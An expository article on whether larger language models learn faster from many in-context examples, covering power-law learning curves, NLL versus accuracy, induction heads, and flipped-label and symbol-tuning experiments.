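# How model size changes the speed of learning from hundreds of in-context examples

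## What in-context learning is and how its speed is measured

A large language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far. Training on an enormous amount of text sets the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine those probabilities. In-context learning is improvement at a task from examples in the prompt, the text a user supplies, with no change to the parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which laid out much of the vocabulary that researchers still use for in-context learning. They thought it plausible that this ability would grow strongly with model size. Testing whether larger models learn faster from examples requires a definition of "faster", and the obvious definitions lead to different results.

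### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

Here is a complete prompt of the kind in question:

```
bread → pain
window → fenêtre
sea → mer
cheese →
```

The prompt doesn't mention French or translation, yet a capable model will continue it with "fromage". Each completed line is a worked example of the task, called a shot or demonstration. The number of shots, n, is three here. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as "translate cheese into French", while a few-shot prompt, as Brown and colleagues use the term, typically contains 10 to 100 demonstrations.

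Without the three completed lines, "cheese →" could be followed by almost anything, such as a price, a wine or a Spanish word. The model's predictions before it sees any demonstrations reflect its prior, which *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) treats as a set of probabilities, one for each task the prompt might contain. Demonstrations then shift probability towards the tasks that fit them. A model that starts with a high probability on French translation therefore needs fewer demonstrations to translate "cheese" into French than one that starts with a high probability on prices.

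In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on pairs like these, adjusting its parameters after each batch so that the French word becomes more probable. Brown and colleagues say this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The changed parameters affect the model's response to every later prompt. The improvement from in-context learning, by contrast, lasts only while the three lines are in the prompt. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the parameters of a deployed model stay frozen while it generates text, and most designs have no long-term memory that a prompt could edit.

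It is debatable whether this is learning. GPT-3 had certainly seen French in training, so the demonstrations above may only indicate which familiar task to perform. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises an old one. The measurements described below don't distinguish between these possibilities either, because they record only how the model's answers change as demonstrations are added.

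### How prompts came to hold hundreds of examples

A model's context window limits n. The window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, so Brown and colleagues used at most 100 demonstrations. According to Google's developer guide *Long context*, windows then grew to 8,000 tokens, 32,000, 128,000 and, with Google's Gemini models, a million. Using data up to June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the longest windows had grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023. The longest in its table is for Llama 4 Scout, a model from April 2025. Meta's *Llama 4* product page advertises a window of 10 million tokens for it.

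Leading models now commonly have context windows of about a million tokens. In documentation current in October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the prompt can fill 922,000, and Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a million for more than a dozen Claude models, including Opus 5.5. If each demonstration takes about 20 to 200 tokens, as with GPT-3, Astra's prompt can hold roughly 4,500 to 45,000 of them.

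Researchers call a prompt with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations many-shot. Outside users can teach some models by example only in the prompt. OpenAI, for instance, does not offer fine-tuning for Astra. Adding more examples may not help, however. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count rises, an effect it calls context rot.

### Negative log-likelihood and the learning curve

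Measuring progress requires a score for each answer. The most common score in this field is negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to a stated answer, usually the correct one. If the model gives "fromage" a probability of 1, the NLL is 0. A probability of 0.61 gives an NLL of 0.5, 0.37 gives 1, and 0.14 gives 2. A lower NLL means the model gave the answer a higher probability, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69. When an answer has several tokens, its NLL is the sum of the tokens' NLLs, because their probabilities multiply.

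Experimenters average NLL over many questions. A few confident mistakes can dominate this average because NLL grows without limit as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) therefore clipped all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 before taking logarithms, which caps the penalty for any one answer at about 6.9.

A learning curve plots NLL, or accuracy, against the number of shots, n. The experimenter fills the prompt with n demonstrations, adds a new question, and records the probability of the correct answer, then repeats this with other questions and other values of n. The word "learning" also describes a model's progress during training, but along an in-context curve the parameters stay fixed and only the prompt gets longer.

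To compare sizes, researchers draw one such curve per model. Model size, N, is the number of trained parameters. Brown and colleagues compared eight models they had trained, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Counting conventions vary slightly. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, because its scaling trends are clearer without them.

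### Three terms that shape the curve

Many researchers summarise a learning curve with a power law:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + F

The multiplier C sets the starting level. At one shot, n^(−α) equals 1, so the NLL is C + F, and a model with a smaller C is better from the start. Papers often call C the intercept because it sets the height of the line on a logarithmic plot. The law is undefined at zero shots, where n^(−α) becomes infinite, so the fit has to exclude zero-shot scores. The prior therefore enters the formula only through its effect on the early part of the curve.

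The exponent α sets the rate of improvement. Each doubling of the shots multiplies the part of the NLL above the floor by 2^(−α), so that part shrinks by 13% per doubling when α = 0.2 and by 24% when α = 0.4. Going from 500 shots to 1,000 shrinks it by the same percentage as going from 5 to 10, but takes a hundred times as many additional examples.

F is the floor, the NLL that remains however many shots the prompt holds. Part of it may come from the model's limits and part from the task. Suppose an answer is "yes" 70% of the time and nothing in the question reveals when. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calculates that always giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 results in an average NLL of 0.764, while always giving it 0.7 results in 0.611, the lowest possible. More demonstrations would not reduce this remaining error, because it comes from the task.

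Notation varies between papers. Arora and colleagues use K both for the floor of the power law and, in a separate law, for efficiency, meaning how much evidence a model draws from each shot. Writing F for the floor avoids confusing the two.

### One threshold, two explanations

Researchers and users alike tend to ask how many examples a model needs to reach a given standard. Turning the power law around gives the answer:

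n = (C / (target NLL − F))^(1/α)

Consider three hypothetical models, all with F = 0. The small model has a starting level of C = 2 and an exponent of α = 0.2. One larger model has C = 2 and α = 0.4, and the other has C = 1 and α = 0.2.

| Invented model | C | α | Shots to reach NLL 0.5 (probability 0.61) | Shots to reach NLL 0.25 (probability 0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 0.2 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
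| Larger, higher rate | 2 | 0.4 | 32 | about 181 |
| Larger, better start | 1 | 0.2 | 32 | 1,024 |

The two larger models each need 32 shots to reach an NLL of 0.5, while the small model needs 1,024. The larger model with the better start needs fewer shots because its initial NLL is lower. It improves by 13% per doubling of shots, exactly as the small model does. Someone who saw only the shot counts at 0.5 would miss this and report that size made learning 32 times as fast.

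At the stricter target, a model with the better start keeps its advantage over the small model at a factor of 32, as it would for any target that both models reach after their first shot. With the higher rate, the advantage grows to a factor of 181. This difference can determine whether a target is reachable in practice. If each shot takes 100 tokens, the model with the higher rate needs 181 shots, or about 18,000 tokens, while the small model's 32,768 shots would take 3.3 million tokens, which is more than fits in the context windows that OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

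Which of the larger models performs better also depends on the number of shots. At 8 shots, the model with the better start has the lower NLL, 0.66 against 0.87. The curves cross at 32 shots, and beyond that the model with the higher rate always has the lower NLL. So neither a single threshold nor a comparison at one number of shots is enough to determine whether size changed the rate or only the start. Researchers fit such laws to real models of different sizes because making this distinction requires the whole curve, or at least several well-spaced points on it.

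A lower loss floor can also look like faster learning. Kaplan and colleagues describe ordinary training with a similar equation, in which one term depends only on model size and another falls as a power of the number of training steps, with the same exponent for every size. Under this equation, a bigger model reaches any given loss in fewer steps even though the falling term is identical for all sizes.

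### Accuracy can give a different ranking

Many experiments report accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Accuracy is easier to interpret than NLL, but it discards information, because a correct answer with a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99. When experimenters use a cut-off to turn probabilities into decisions, as a spam filter does, accuracy also depends partly on where they set the cut-off.

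NLL can therefore improve substantially while accuracy doesn't change. Suppose a wrong answer keeps a probability of 0.5 while added demonstrations raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.40. The NLL falls from 3.0 to 0.9, but accuracy stays at zero until the correct answer becomes more probable than the wrong one, and then it jumps. An accuracy plot would make this gradual learning look sudden.

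The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) sets out the algebra for a simple case in which a model has accuracy a, gives the correct answer a probability of 1 − γ whenever it is right, and gives it γ whenever it is wrong. The average NLL (log-perplexity, in that paper's terms) is then

NLL = −a·log(1 − γ) − (1 − a)·log γ

For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always puts 80% on its answer (γ = 0.2) would have an NLL of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but always puts 98% on its answer (γ = 0.02) would have a worse NLL, 0.60, despite being more accurate. It would have to be right nearly 88% of the time to match the first model's NLL. A model that always puts 100% on its answer would have an infinite NLL if it made even one mistake.

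Both rankings are legitimate because accuracy and NLL measure different things. Accuracy suits a user who will act on the model's top answer, while NLL suits one who needs the probabilities. NLL also registers gradual change, so it is better for estimating a rate. But if extra shots make a model more confident as well as more accurate, its accuracy can rise while its NLL gets worse. Anyone who claims that size speeds up learning should therefore specify which curve they mean.

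### Models near their ceiling

Larger models often start out better at a task, which complicates any measure of improvement. A model that begins at 95% accuracy can gain at most five points. Suppose the same demonstrations take this model to 98% and a smaller one from 50% to 80%. The smaller model seems to learn ten times as fast if speed is measured in points gained, even though both models eliminate three-fifths of their errors.

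Subtraction causes the same problem with NLL. In the table above, the small model and the model with the better start have the same exponent. Between 1 and 32 shots, the small model's NLL falls from 2 to 1 and the other's falls from 1 to 0.5. Both models halve their NLL, but the small model's drop is twice as large, so by that measure it learns twice as fast. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which compares models with different internal designs, separates improvement from absolute performance by measuring how much better each model predicts later tokens than the token at position 50. This subtracts the starting level, but a model that predicts badly at position 50 has more room to improve, so part of a large gain may reflect a poor start.

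Proportional improvements also mislead once a curve nears its floor. If the model with the higher rate has a floor of 0.25, with C = 2 and α = 0.4 unchanged, it takes 181 shots to reach an NLL of 0.5, and half of that NLL is floor. Doubling the shots shrinks only the other half, so the total falls by 12%. The small model, with half the exponent and no floor, improves by 13% per doubling. A fast learner near its floor can therefore look almost the same as a slow learner far from its own. An experimenter can tell them apart only with measurements from early in the curve, before the floor makes up much of the score, or with a task hard enough that neither model comes near its floor.

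## Larger models and early context in ordinary text

Before prompts could hold hundreds of demonstrations, researchers compared model sizes on ordinary text. A passage of text also has a learning curve, because later words are easier to predict than earlier ones. For example, "defendant" is a far better guess after three paragraphs about a trial than at the start. This curve still plots NLL, which these papers call loss, but against the number of tokens instead of shots.

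### Loss by position in a passage

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, mostly in passages of 1,024 tokens. Most of their results average the loss over the whole passage, but an appendix gives the loss by token position, T. For a model of a given size, loss fell roughly as a power law in T, the same form as the curve for the number of shots.

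Larger models had a lower loss at every position except the first, where no model has context. They also improved faster over the early tokens. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that larger models detect patterns more efficiently from little context.

Training on very short passages can also produce good early predictions. In the same appendix, even modestly sized models trained on eight-token passages could beat the largest model trained on 1,024-token passages at predicting very early tokens. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to the short-passage models being able to devote all their capacity to those few positions.

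The power law may also come more from the text than from the models, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged. *L²M* (2025) supports this possibility. It estimates the mutual information between two parts of a text, which is how much knowing one part helps predict the other, and finds that this grows as a power law with length. If language has this structure, any competent model's loss might fall in a similar way, and only the differences between models would be evidence of the effect of size.

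### The GPT-3 claim

Later in 2020, Brown and colleagues made a stronger claim about tasks, that larger models make "increasingly efficient use of in-context information". Their main illustration was a puzzle in which the model removes random characters inserted into a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". Accuracy rose more steeply with the number of demonstrations in larger models. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, solved 8% of the puzzles from an instruction alone, 45% with one demonstration and about 67% with 100.

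This is good evidence that the largest model learned something from the prompt, since such puzzles are probably uncommon in training text. It is weaker evidence about the rate of learning, because an answer counted only if the whole word was right, which can hide gradual improvement in the smaller models.

Brown and colleagues also averaged accuracy over 42 benchmarks and found that few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores. They cautioned against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark, and individual results vary a good deal. The table below gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from zero-shot to few-shot prompts on four of the tests. WebQuestions and TriviaQA consist of factual questions. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

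| Test (shots) | 125 million parameters | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (64) | +3.7 | +16.9 | +25.3 | +27.1 |
| TriviaQA (64) | +2.8 | +11.0 | +15.7 | +6.9 |
| LAMBADA (15) | −20.7 | +11.0 | +8.8 | +10.2 |
| HellaSwag (20) | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The WebQuestions results fit the claim well. On TriviaQA, the gain from demonstrations peaks at 13 billion parameters and then falls by more than half. The largest model had less room to improve because it answered 64% of the questions without demonstrations. This doesn't fully explain the drop, since demonstrations eliminated 27% of the 13-billion-parameter model's errors but only 19% of the largest model's. On LAMBADA, demonstrations badly hurt the smallest model and helped the larger ones, but the benefit was about the same for all models with at least 2.7 billion parameters. On HellaSwag,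 demonstrations made almost no difference at any size.

The benefit of demonstrations often grew with model size, as Brown and colleagues said, but not on every task. A gap between two scores also isn't enough to distinguish the rate of improvement from the starting level.

### A gain that hardly changes with size

Two years later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic obtained a result that seems to contradict both papers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), they returned to ordinary text and measured how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. They chose these positions somewhat arbitrarily, but the language and type of document are usually clear by the 50th token, and the 500th was near the end of their 512-token test passages.

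The difference was about 0.4 nats (the unit of NLL when it uses natural logarithms) for almost every fully trained model, from tiny two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. A drop of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Only one-layer models had a much smaller difference. When Olsson and colleagues instead measured from various starting positions to the 8,192nd token, the difference still varied only slightly between models, and from some starting positions it was slightly larger for the small models.

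The larger models were still better at every position compared, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, large and small models improved by roughly the same amount. Around the 100th token, the small models improved slightly faster. Olsson and colleagues attributed this to the small models picking up easy information that the large models had already used.

This agrees with what Kaplan and colleagues saw at early tokens. As an invented example, two models both have a loss of 9 at the first token. The small model's loss at token T is 4 + 5·T^(−0.56), and the larger model's is 3 + 6·T^(−0.62).

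| Token position | Small model's loss | Larger model's loss | Larger model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.38 | 4.44 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 4.56 | 3.53 | 1.03 |
| 500 | 4.15 | 3.13 | 1.03 |

Both models improve by about 0.4 nats between tokens 50 and 500, so they get the same score on Olsson and colleagues' measure. But the larger model reaches a loss of 4.5 by token 10, while the small one takes about 61 tokens. The larger model also improves more in total from the first token, by 5.87 nats against 4.85, but the score doesn't include this difference because it arises before token 50.

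The larger model in this example also has a higher exponent, so a constant score doesn't rule out a faster proportional fall. But it doesn't establish one either, because two models that differed only in their floors would also have equal scores. In that case, though, the larger model would also be ahead at the first token, which isn't what Kaplan and colleagues found.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models may need less from the context because they know more about the world. They also note that improving by 0.4 nats is probably harder from a lower starting loss, so a large model with the same score as a small one could be better at in-context learning. They could not explain why the two effects should balance so closely. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* warns that a model can also raise its score by getting worse at early tokens.

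### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues looked for the mechanism that produces the later gain. They focused on attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on another head in an earlier layer that adds information to each token about the one before it, so a one-layer model can't form induction heads in the usual way.

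The name "Dursley" recurs in the opening of *Harry Potter*, and a model with induction heads becomes better at completing it. The same mechanism also causes errors, because after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the model gives a lower probability to "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appears.

Some induction heads match categories as well as exact words, which comes close to learning a task from demonstrations. Olsson and colleagues gave their 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June lion: 0" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. On problems like this, one head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category.

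The evidence that induction heads cause most of the later gain is strong for small models. The heads form early in training, when the gain jumps from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. When Olsson and colleagues altered one-layer models so that they could form these heads, the jump appeared there too. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain. Olsson and colleagues didn't run removal tests on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational. But if every model with at least two layers relies on this mechanism, the similarity of the later gain across sizes is less surprising.

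The removal tests also exposed a weakness in the score. In the small attention-only models, removing most of the other heads increased the score. Olsson and colleagues think the damage made ordinary prediction worse and so left more room for context to improve predictions.

*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) provides separate evidence that larger models get more of their information from nearby text. It compares three models by how much each prediction changes as the available context grows, and finds that distant tokens have lower importance scores in the larger models. But these scores add up to 1 for each prediction, so they measure shares. A larger model could gain as much from distant text as a smaller one and still have a lower share from it, because it gains more from nearby text.

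### Context lengths up to 32,768 tokens

Olsson and colleagues' main score stops at 500 tokens, which is only a few to a few dozen demonstrations. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, studied much longer contexts at Meta. They took Llama 2 models of four sizes (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters), trained each on another 400 billion tokens with longer passages, and fitted a separate curve to each:

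L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ

Here c is the context length in tokens, γ is the floor, and β is the exponent, which the previous section called α. In this formula, α is a length in tokens that helps set the height of the curve, and α^β equals the previous section's multiplier C.

Xiong and colleagues report that the exponent β was larger for larger models, and conclude that larger models use context more effectively. For the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context multiplied the part of the loss above the floor by about 0.7, which corresponds to a β of about 0.51. Because the fit separates β from the starting level and the floor, it provides direct evidence that the rate of improvement rises with size, which the GPT-3 benchmark gaps do not.

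This doesn't conflict with the constant gain that Olsson and colleagues found, since the two invented models above also have different exponents but equal later gains. But the four models differed in more than size. Xiong and colleagues trained the two larger ones on shorter passages (16,384 tokens instead of 32,768) and with a lower learning rate. The exponents also depend on the fitted floors. If a fit puts a model's floor too high, the remaining loss will seem to fall faster than it does, and the exponent will be too large.

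### What token position leaves out

Even in ordinary text, loss at each token position is an imperfect measure of how well a model uses context. The beginning of a document may be harder or easier to predict than the middle for reasons unrelated to context, such as a title or a standard opening. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) uses a dataset that removes this bias by randomly shifting where each sequence starts. If loss is then lower at token 100 than at token 90, the ten extra tokens must have helped. A flat curve is still ambiguous, because the extra tokens may contain nothing useful or the model may be unable to use them.

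The bigger limitation is that average loss mixes many kinds of prediction, including grammar, topic and repeated names. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their measure, which they chose because it doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks. Learning a task could change such an average very little. Suppose a prompt consists of 50-token demonstrations, each with a one-token label that the model has to learn to predict. If the label's NLL falls from 1.0 to 0.2 nats, the model has learned the task fairly well, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.016 nats. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss varied by about 0.05 between training runs, which is about three times as much.

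A long passage also differs from a long list of demonstrations. A context of 32,768 tokens would hold roughly 160 to 1,600 demonstrations of 20 to 200 tokens each, but the documents behind Xiong and colleagues' curves don't repeat one task hundreds of times. A model whose predictions improve steadily over a long novel may be keeping track of characters and plot, which doesn't necessarily help it infer a rule from labelled examples.

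Ordinary text also tends to agree with what a model learned in training, so a low loss after ten tokens doesn't show whether the model inferred a pattern or recognised a familiar one. Telling these apart requires prompts in which the model's existing knowledge gives the wrong answer.

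## Flipped labels that contradict what a model knows

Flipped labels are systematically swapped labels in a prompt's demonstrations. For example, a prompt might mark every glowing film review "negative" and every scathing one "positive", then ask for the label of a new review. This tests whether a model has learned the rule in the prompt, in which case it will give the swapped label, or only recognises a familiar task and will give the usual one.

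Much of the later work on flipped labels starts from an experiment by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They tested five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, the last two in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The models sorted short texts into two classes in six tasks, which included judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations, 16 per class. Lu and colleagues flipped the labels of a growing share of the demonstrations, from none to all, and scored the models' answers to 100 new questions per task against the true labels.

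### Why accuracy below chance matters

With two equally common labels, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. A model that ignores flipped demonstrations keeps its usual accuracy, and a model confused by them moves towards 50%. To score well below 50%, a model must tell the two classes apart and systematically give the wrong label. A model that is normally right 90% of the time and flips perfectly will score 10%. A score far below chance therefore indicates that the demonstrations have overridden the model's prior.

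Small models sometimes gave an answer that was neither label, for instance by trying to answer a question they were supposed to classify. Such answers also lower accuracy, so a low score is evidence that a model is overriding its prior knowledge only if it is choosing between the two labels.

InstructGPT's text-davinci-002 had the clearest result, with average accuracy falling from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. If it had reversed every answer, its accuracy would have been 9.7%, so it followed the flipped labels on most questions but not all. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy changed little and often stayed above chance even when every label was flipped.

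The larger models were more accurate with correct labels, so they presumably had stronger priors to overcome, yet the same 32 demonstrations changed their answers more. This suggests that they learned more from each demonstration. However, Lu and colleagues didn't measure the speed of learning, because they varied the share of flipped labels and kept the number of demonstrations fixed. A small model that still gives the usual labels after 32 demonstrations might give the flipped ones after 300.

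### The GPT-3 exception

With every label flipped, GPT-3 models could drop to chance accuracy, but none fell significantly below it, which means the demonstrations weakened the prior without replacing it. The largest, davinci, has about 175 billion parameters, far more than many models people call large.

Lu and colleagues dealt with this by classing all GPT-3 models as "small" because they behaved alike. This makes the claim about size partly circular, since a model that can't flip its answers counts as small however many parameters it has. The sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models weren't public either, so Lu and colleagues assumed their order from smallest to largest. PaLM provides the cleanest comparison because its three versions had the same training data and differed only in size.

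Part of davinci's failure may have a simpler cause, since it scored no better than chance on two of the tasks even with correct labels. If a model can't tell duplicate questions from different ones, it can't reverse its answers when the labels are flipped.

The effect of flipped labels also depended on the task. When models classified sentences as subjective or objective, flipped labels lowered the accuracy of every model in every family, including the smallest. There is therefore no single size at which models become able to override a prior. Lu and colleagues couldn't explain why the models' answers were easier to flip on this task.

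### Labels that mean nothing

A model might fail to flip its answers because its prior is too strong or because it can't learn any new rule from the prompt. To distinguish these explanations, Lu and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words, so that negative reviews became "foo" and positive ones "bar". With these labels, the model's knowledge of the word "negative" neither helps nor hinders it.

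Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels had no meaning. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM scored near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored well above it. Small models could still do easier tasks, such as classifying sentiment.

The middle of the range is the most informative. InstructGPT's text-curie-001 labelled 94% of film reviews correctly when the labels were "foo" and "bar". With flipped labels, it followed the demonstrations 74 percentage points less often. It could clearly learn a two-way rule from 32 demonstrations, so its failure with flipped labels must have come largely from the labels' meaning. The smallest Codex model had a similar weakness. Its accuracy with meaningless labels dropped when the prompt introduced each example with words like "Review"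 and "Sentiment" instead of "Input" and "Output", perhaps because these words made the model favour the usual labels.

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations in this test, and extra demonstrations raised accuracy more in large models than in small ones. This is better evidence about the rate of learning than the GPT-3 benchmarks, where large models often began with higher scores. Here, all models should start at about chance, because nothing before the first demonstration indicates which class "foo" stands for. Large models still have an advantage because they are better at interpreting the reviews. When Lu and colleagues replaced every word of the inputs with another word from the prompt, even the largest models fell to chance on almost every task.

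The advantage of size was less consistent when the inputs were lists of numbers instead of text. Each list was labelled according to whether a hidden weighted sum of its numbers was above or below a threshold. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat chance by 19 percentage points and the smaller ones by at most 9. All three PaLM models could do the task with up to eight numbers per list, the most that Lu and colleagues tried with them. The 540-billion-parameter version was hardly better than the 8-billion one, although size had helped PaLM with text. A standard statistical classifier did at least as well as any of the language models.

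### Instruction tuning and an attempted repair

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. This training helped the models learn from meaningless labels, especially the smallest model, whose accuracy rose by 9.6 percentage points. But it made it harder for them to learn from flipped labels. No Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, even at 540 billion parameters and with every label flipped. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves the ability to learn a rule from demonstrations but strengthens the prior even more.

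This is plausibly because instruction-tuning data usually describe the task in words and use sensible labels, so a model can often get the answer right without using the demonstrations. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to correct this with further fine-tuning. They removed the instructions from 22 datasets and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols from a set of about 30,000, so the model could learn what the task was only from the demonstrations.

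The symbol-tuned models were tested on flipped labels, which their training had not included. The test flipped the labels of both the demonstrations and the new questions, so accuracy above chance means that a model followed the flipped rule. Symbol tuning raised average accuracy by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, 33.7 for the 62-billion version and 34.0 for the 540-billion version.

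The gains are large partly because the models started far below chance. After symbol tuning, their average accuracy was still not significantly better than guessing, though it was much better on some datasets. Wei and colleagues say symbol tuning partly restored an ability that instruction tuning had removed. The symbol-tuned models followed flipped labels about as well as the original PaLM models, or somewhat better.

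Symbol tuning also shows how much training can substitute for size. The next table gives average accuracy on 11 new tasks with meaningless labels, where guessing would score 42.4%. The prompts included instructions and four demonstrations per class.

| Flan-PaLM version | Before symbol tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 42.4% | 58.2% |
| 62 billion | 57.0% | 71.4% |
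| 540 billion | 70.7% | 80.0% |

After symbol tuning, each of the two smaller models outperformed the untuned model of the next size up. Comparing a symbol-tuned 8-billion-parameter model with an untuned 62-billion-parameter one could therefore suggest that size has no effect on learning from demonstrations.

The training that produced this improvement also made the smallest model less accurate when labels had their normal meanings. Its accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points with instructions and 7.3 without, while the larger models improved slightly. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small model overfitted to the new training and lost some of its prior knowledge. A model that follows its prompt more readily isn't necessarily more useful, since most prompts contain ordinary labels.

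### A theory of why larger models follow noise

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain why size would increase sensitivity to wrong labels in two simplified models that they can analyse exactly. In both, a small version uses only the most important features of the input, while a larger version covers more features and so also picks up more noise.

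The simpler case is a model with a single attention layer that learns to predict a number. Each input is a list of numbers, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them, with weights that change from task to task. The model has to infer the weights from n demonstrations. Inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others. In a film review, words like "positive" would correspond to the directions that vary a lot, and words like "even" or "just" to those that vary little.

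Shi and colleagues measure size by r, the number of directions the attention layer can use (its rank). They prove that the best model of a given size keeps the r strongest directions and ignores the rest. If the prompts used in training were long enough, its average squared error on a new task is approximately

error = F + [(r + 1)·S + r·F + r·σ²] / n

Here S is the signal strength in the directions the model covers, F is the signal strength in the directions it misses, and σ² is the amount of random noise in the demonstrations' labels. A larger r can reduce F because the model misses less of the signal, but it also increases the term in square brackets because each extra direction lets in more noise.

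This has the same form as the power law in the first section, with squared error in place of NLL. F is the floor, the part in brackets is the starting level C, and the exponent is 1 for models of every size. In this theory, size doesn't change the rate of learning, but a larger model starts with a higher error and may end with a lower one.

For example, suppose the total signal and the label noise both have a strength of 1. A small model covers four directions, which contain 90% of the signal, and a larger model covers eight, which contain all of it. The formula gives these errors:

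| Demonstrations | Small model (r = 4) | Larger model (r = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.66 | 1.06 |
| 81 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 800 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The small model is ahead at 16 demonstrations, the number Shi and colleagues used in their experiments. The two are level at 81, and the larger model is far ahead at 800. If the four extra directions contained no signal, the small model would always be ahead, but its lead would shrink from 0.5 at 16 to 0.01 at 800. The disadvantage the theory predicts for large models therefore applies mainly to short prompts.

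In the more complicated case, the label depends on whether two hidden features match, and model size is the number of attention heads. The best small model is a part of the best large one. If 4 of 64 features are important, a small model with 6 heads can handle those 4, while a large model with 14 heads handles all 64. On tasks that involve only the important features, both models pick up the signal, but the small one picks up three-sevenths as much noise as the large one.

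Shi and colleagues then tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five classification tasks. As in the earlier experiments, the larger models were more accurate with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels grew. They also inserted an irrelevant sentence into film reviews and compared the attention scores of two Llama 2 models. The 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both the review and the inserted sentence. This fits the theory, although attention scores don't establish how much a sentence affected the answer.

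The theory explains completely flipped labels less well. Shi and colleagues treat a growing share of flips as growing noise, but this is true only until half the labels are flipped. If the labels are +1 and −1 and a share p of them is flipped at random, the variance of the noise is 4p(1 − p). It peaks at p = 1/2 and returns to zero when every label is flipped, because the demonstrations then follow a consistent rule.

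Size would not change how either simplified model responds to that rule. In the single-layer model, reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction, whatever the rank. In the model with several heads, the best solution consists of matched pairs with opposite signs, so reversing every label leaves the prediction unchanged at every size. The single-layer model has no prior that favours a rule over its opposite, since its training tasks include both equally often. The theory can explain why mixed-up labels disturb large models more, but not why small models keep labelling good reviews "positive" when every demonstration has its label flipped.

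### Can small models flip their answers?

Krishna Kumar (2025) argues in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that small models can't override the meanings of labels at all. He tested eight models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using one, two, four or eight demonstrations. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero for every model and task.

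The rate had to be zero because it counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, and the experiment always makes these two labels different. For a positive review, the answer would have to be both "positive" and "negative". A model would score zero whether it followed the flipped rule perfectly or ignored it.

The same paper also reports a more informative figure, the share of answers that agreed with the flipped labels. After eight flipped demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave the flipped label for 52.6% of short film reviews (SST-2) and 51.6% of longer ones (IMDB). Its accuracy with correct demonstrations was above 92% on both datasets, so the flipped demonstrations changed many answers, but only enough to bring the model to about chance.

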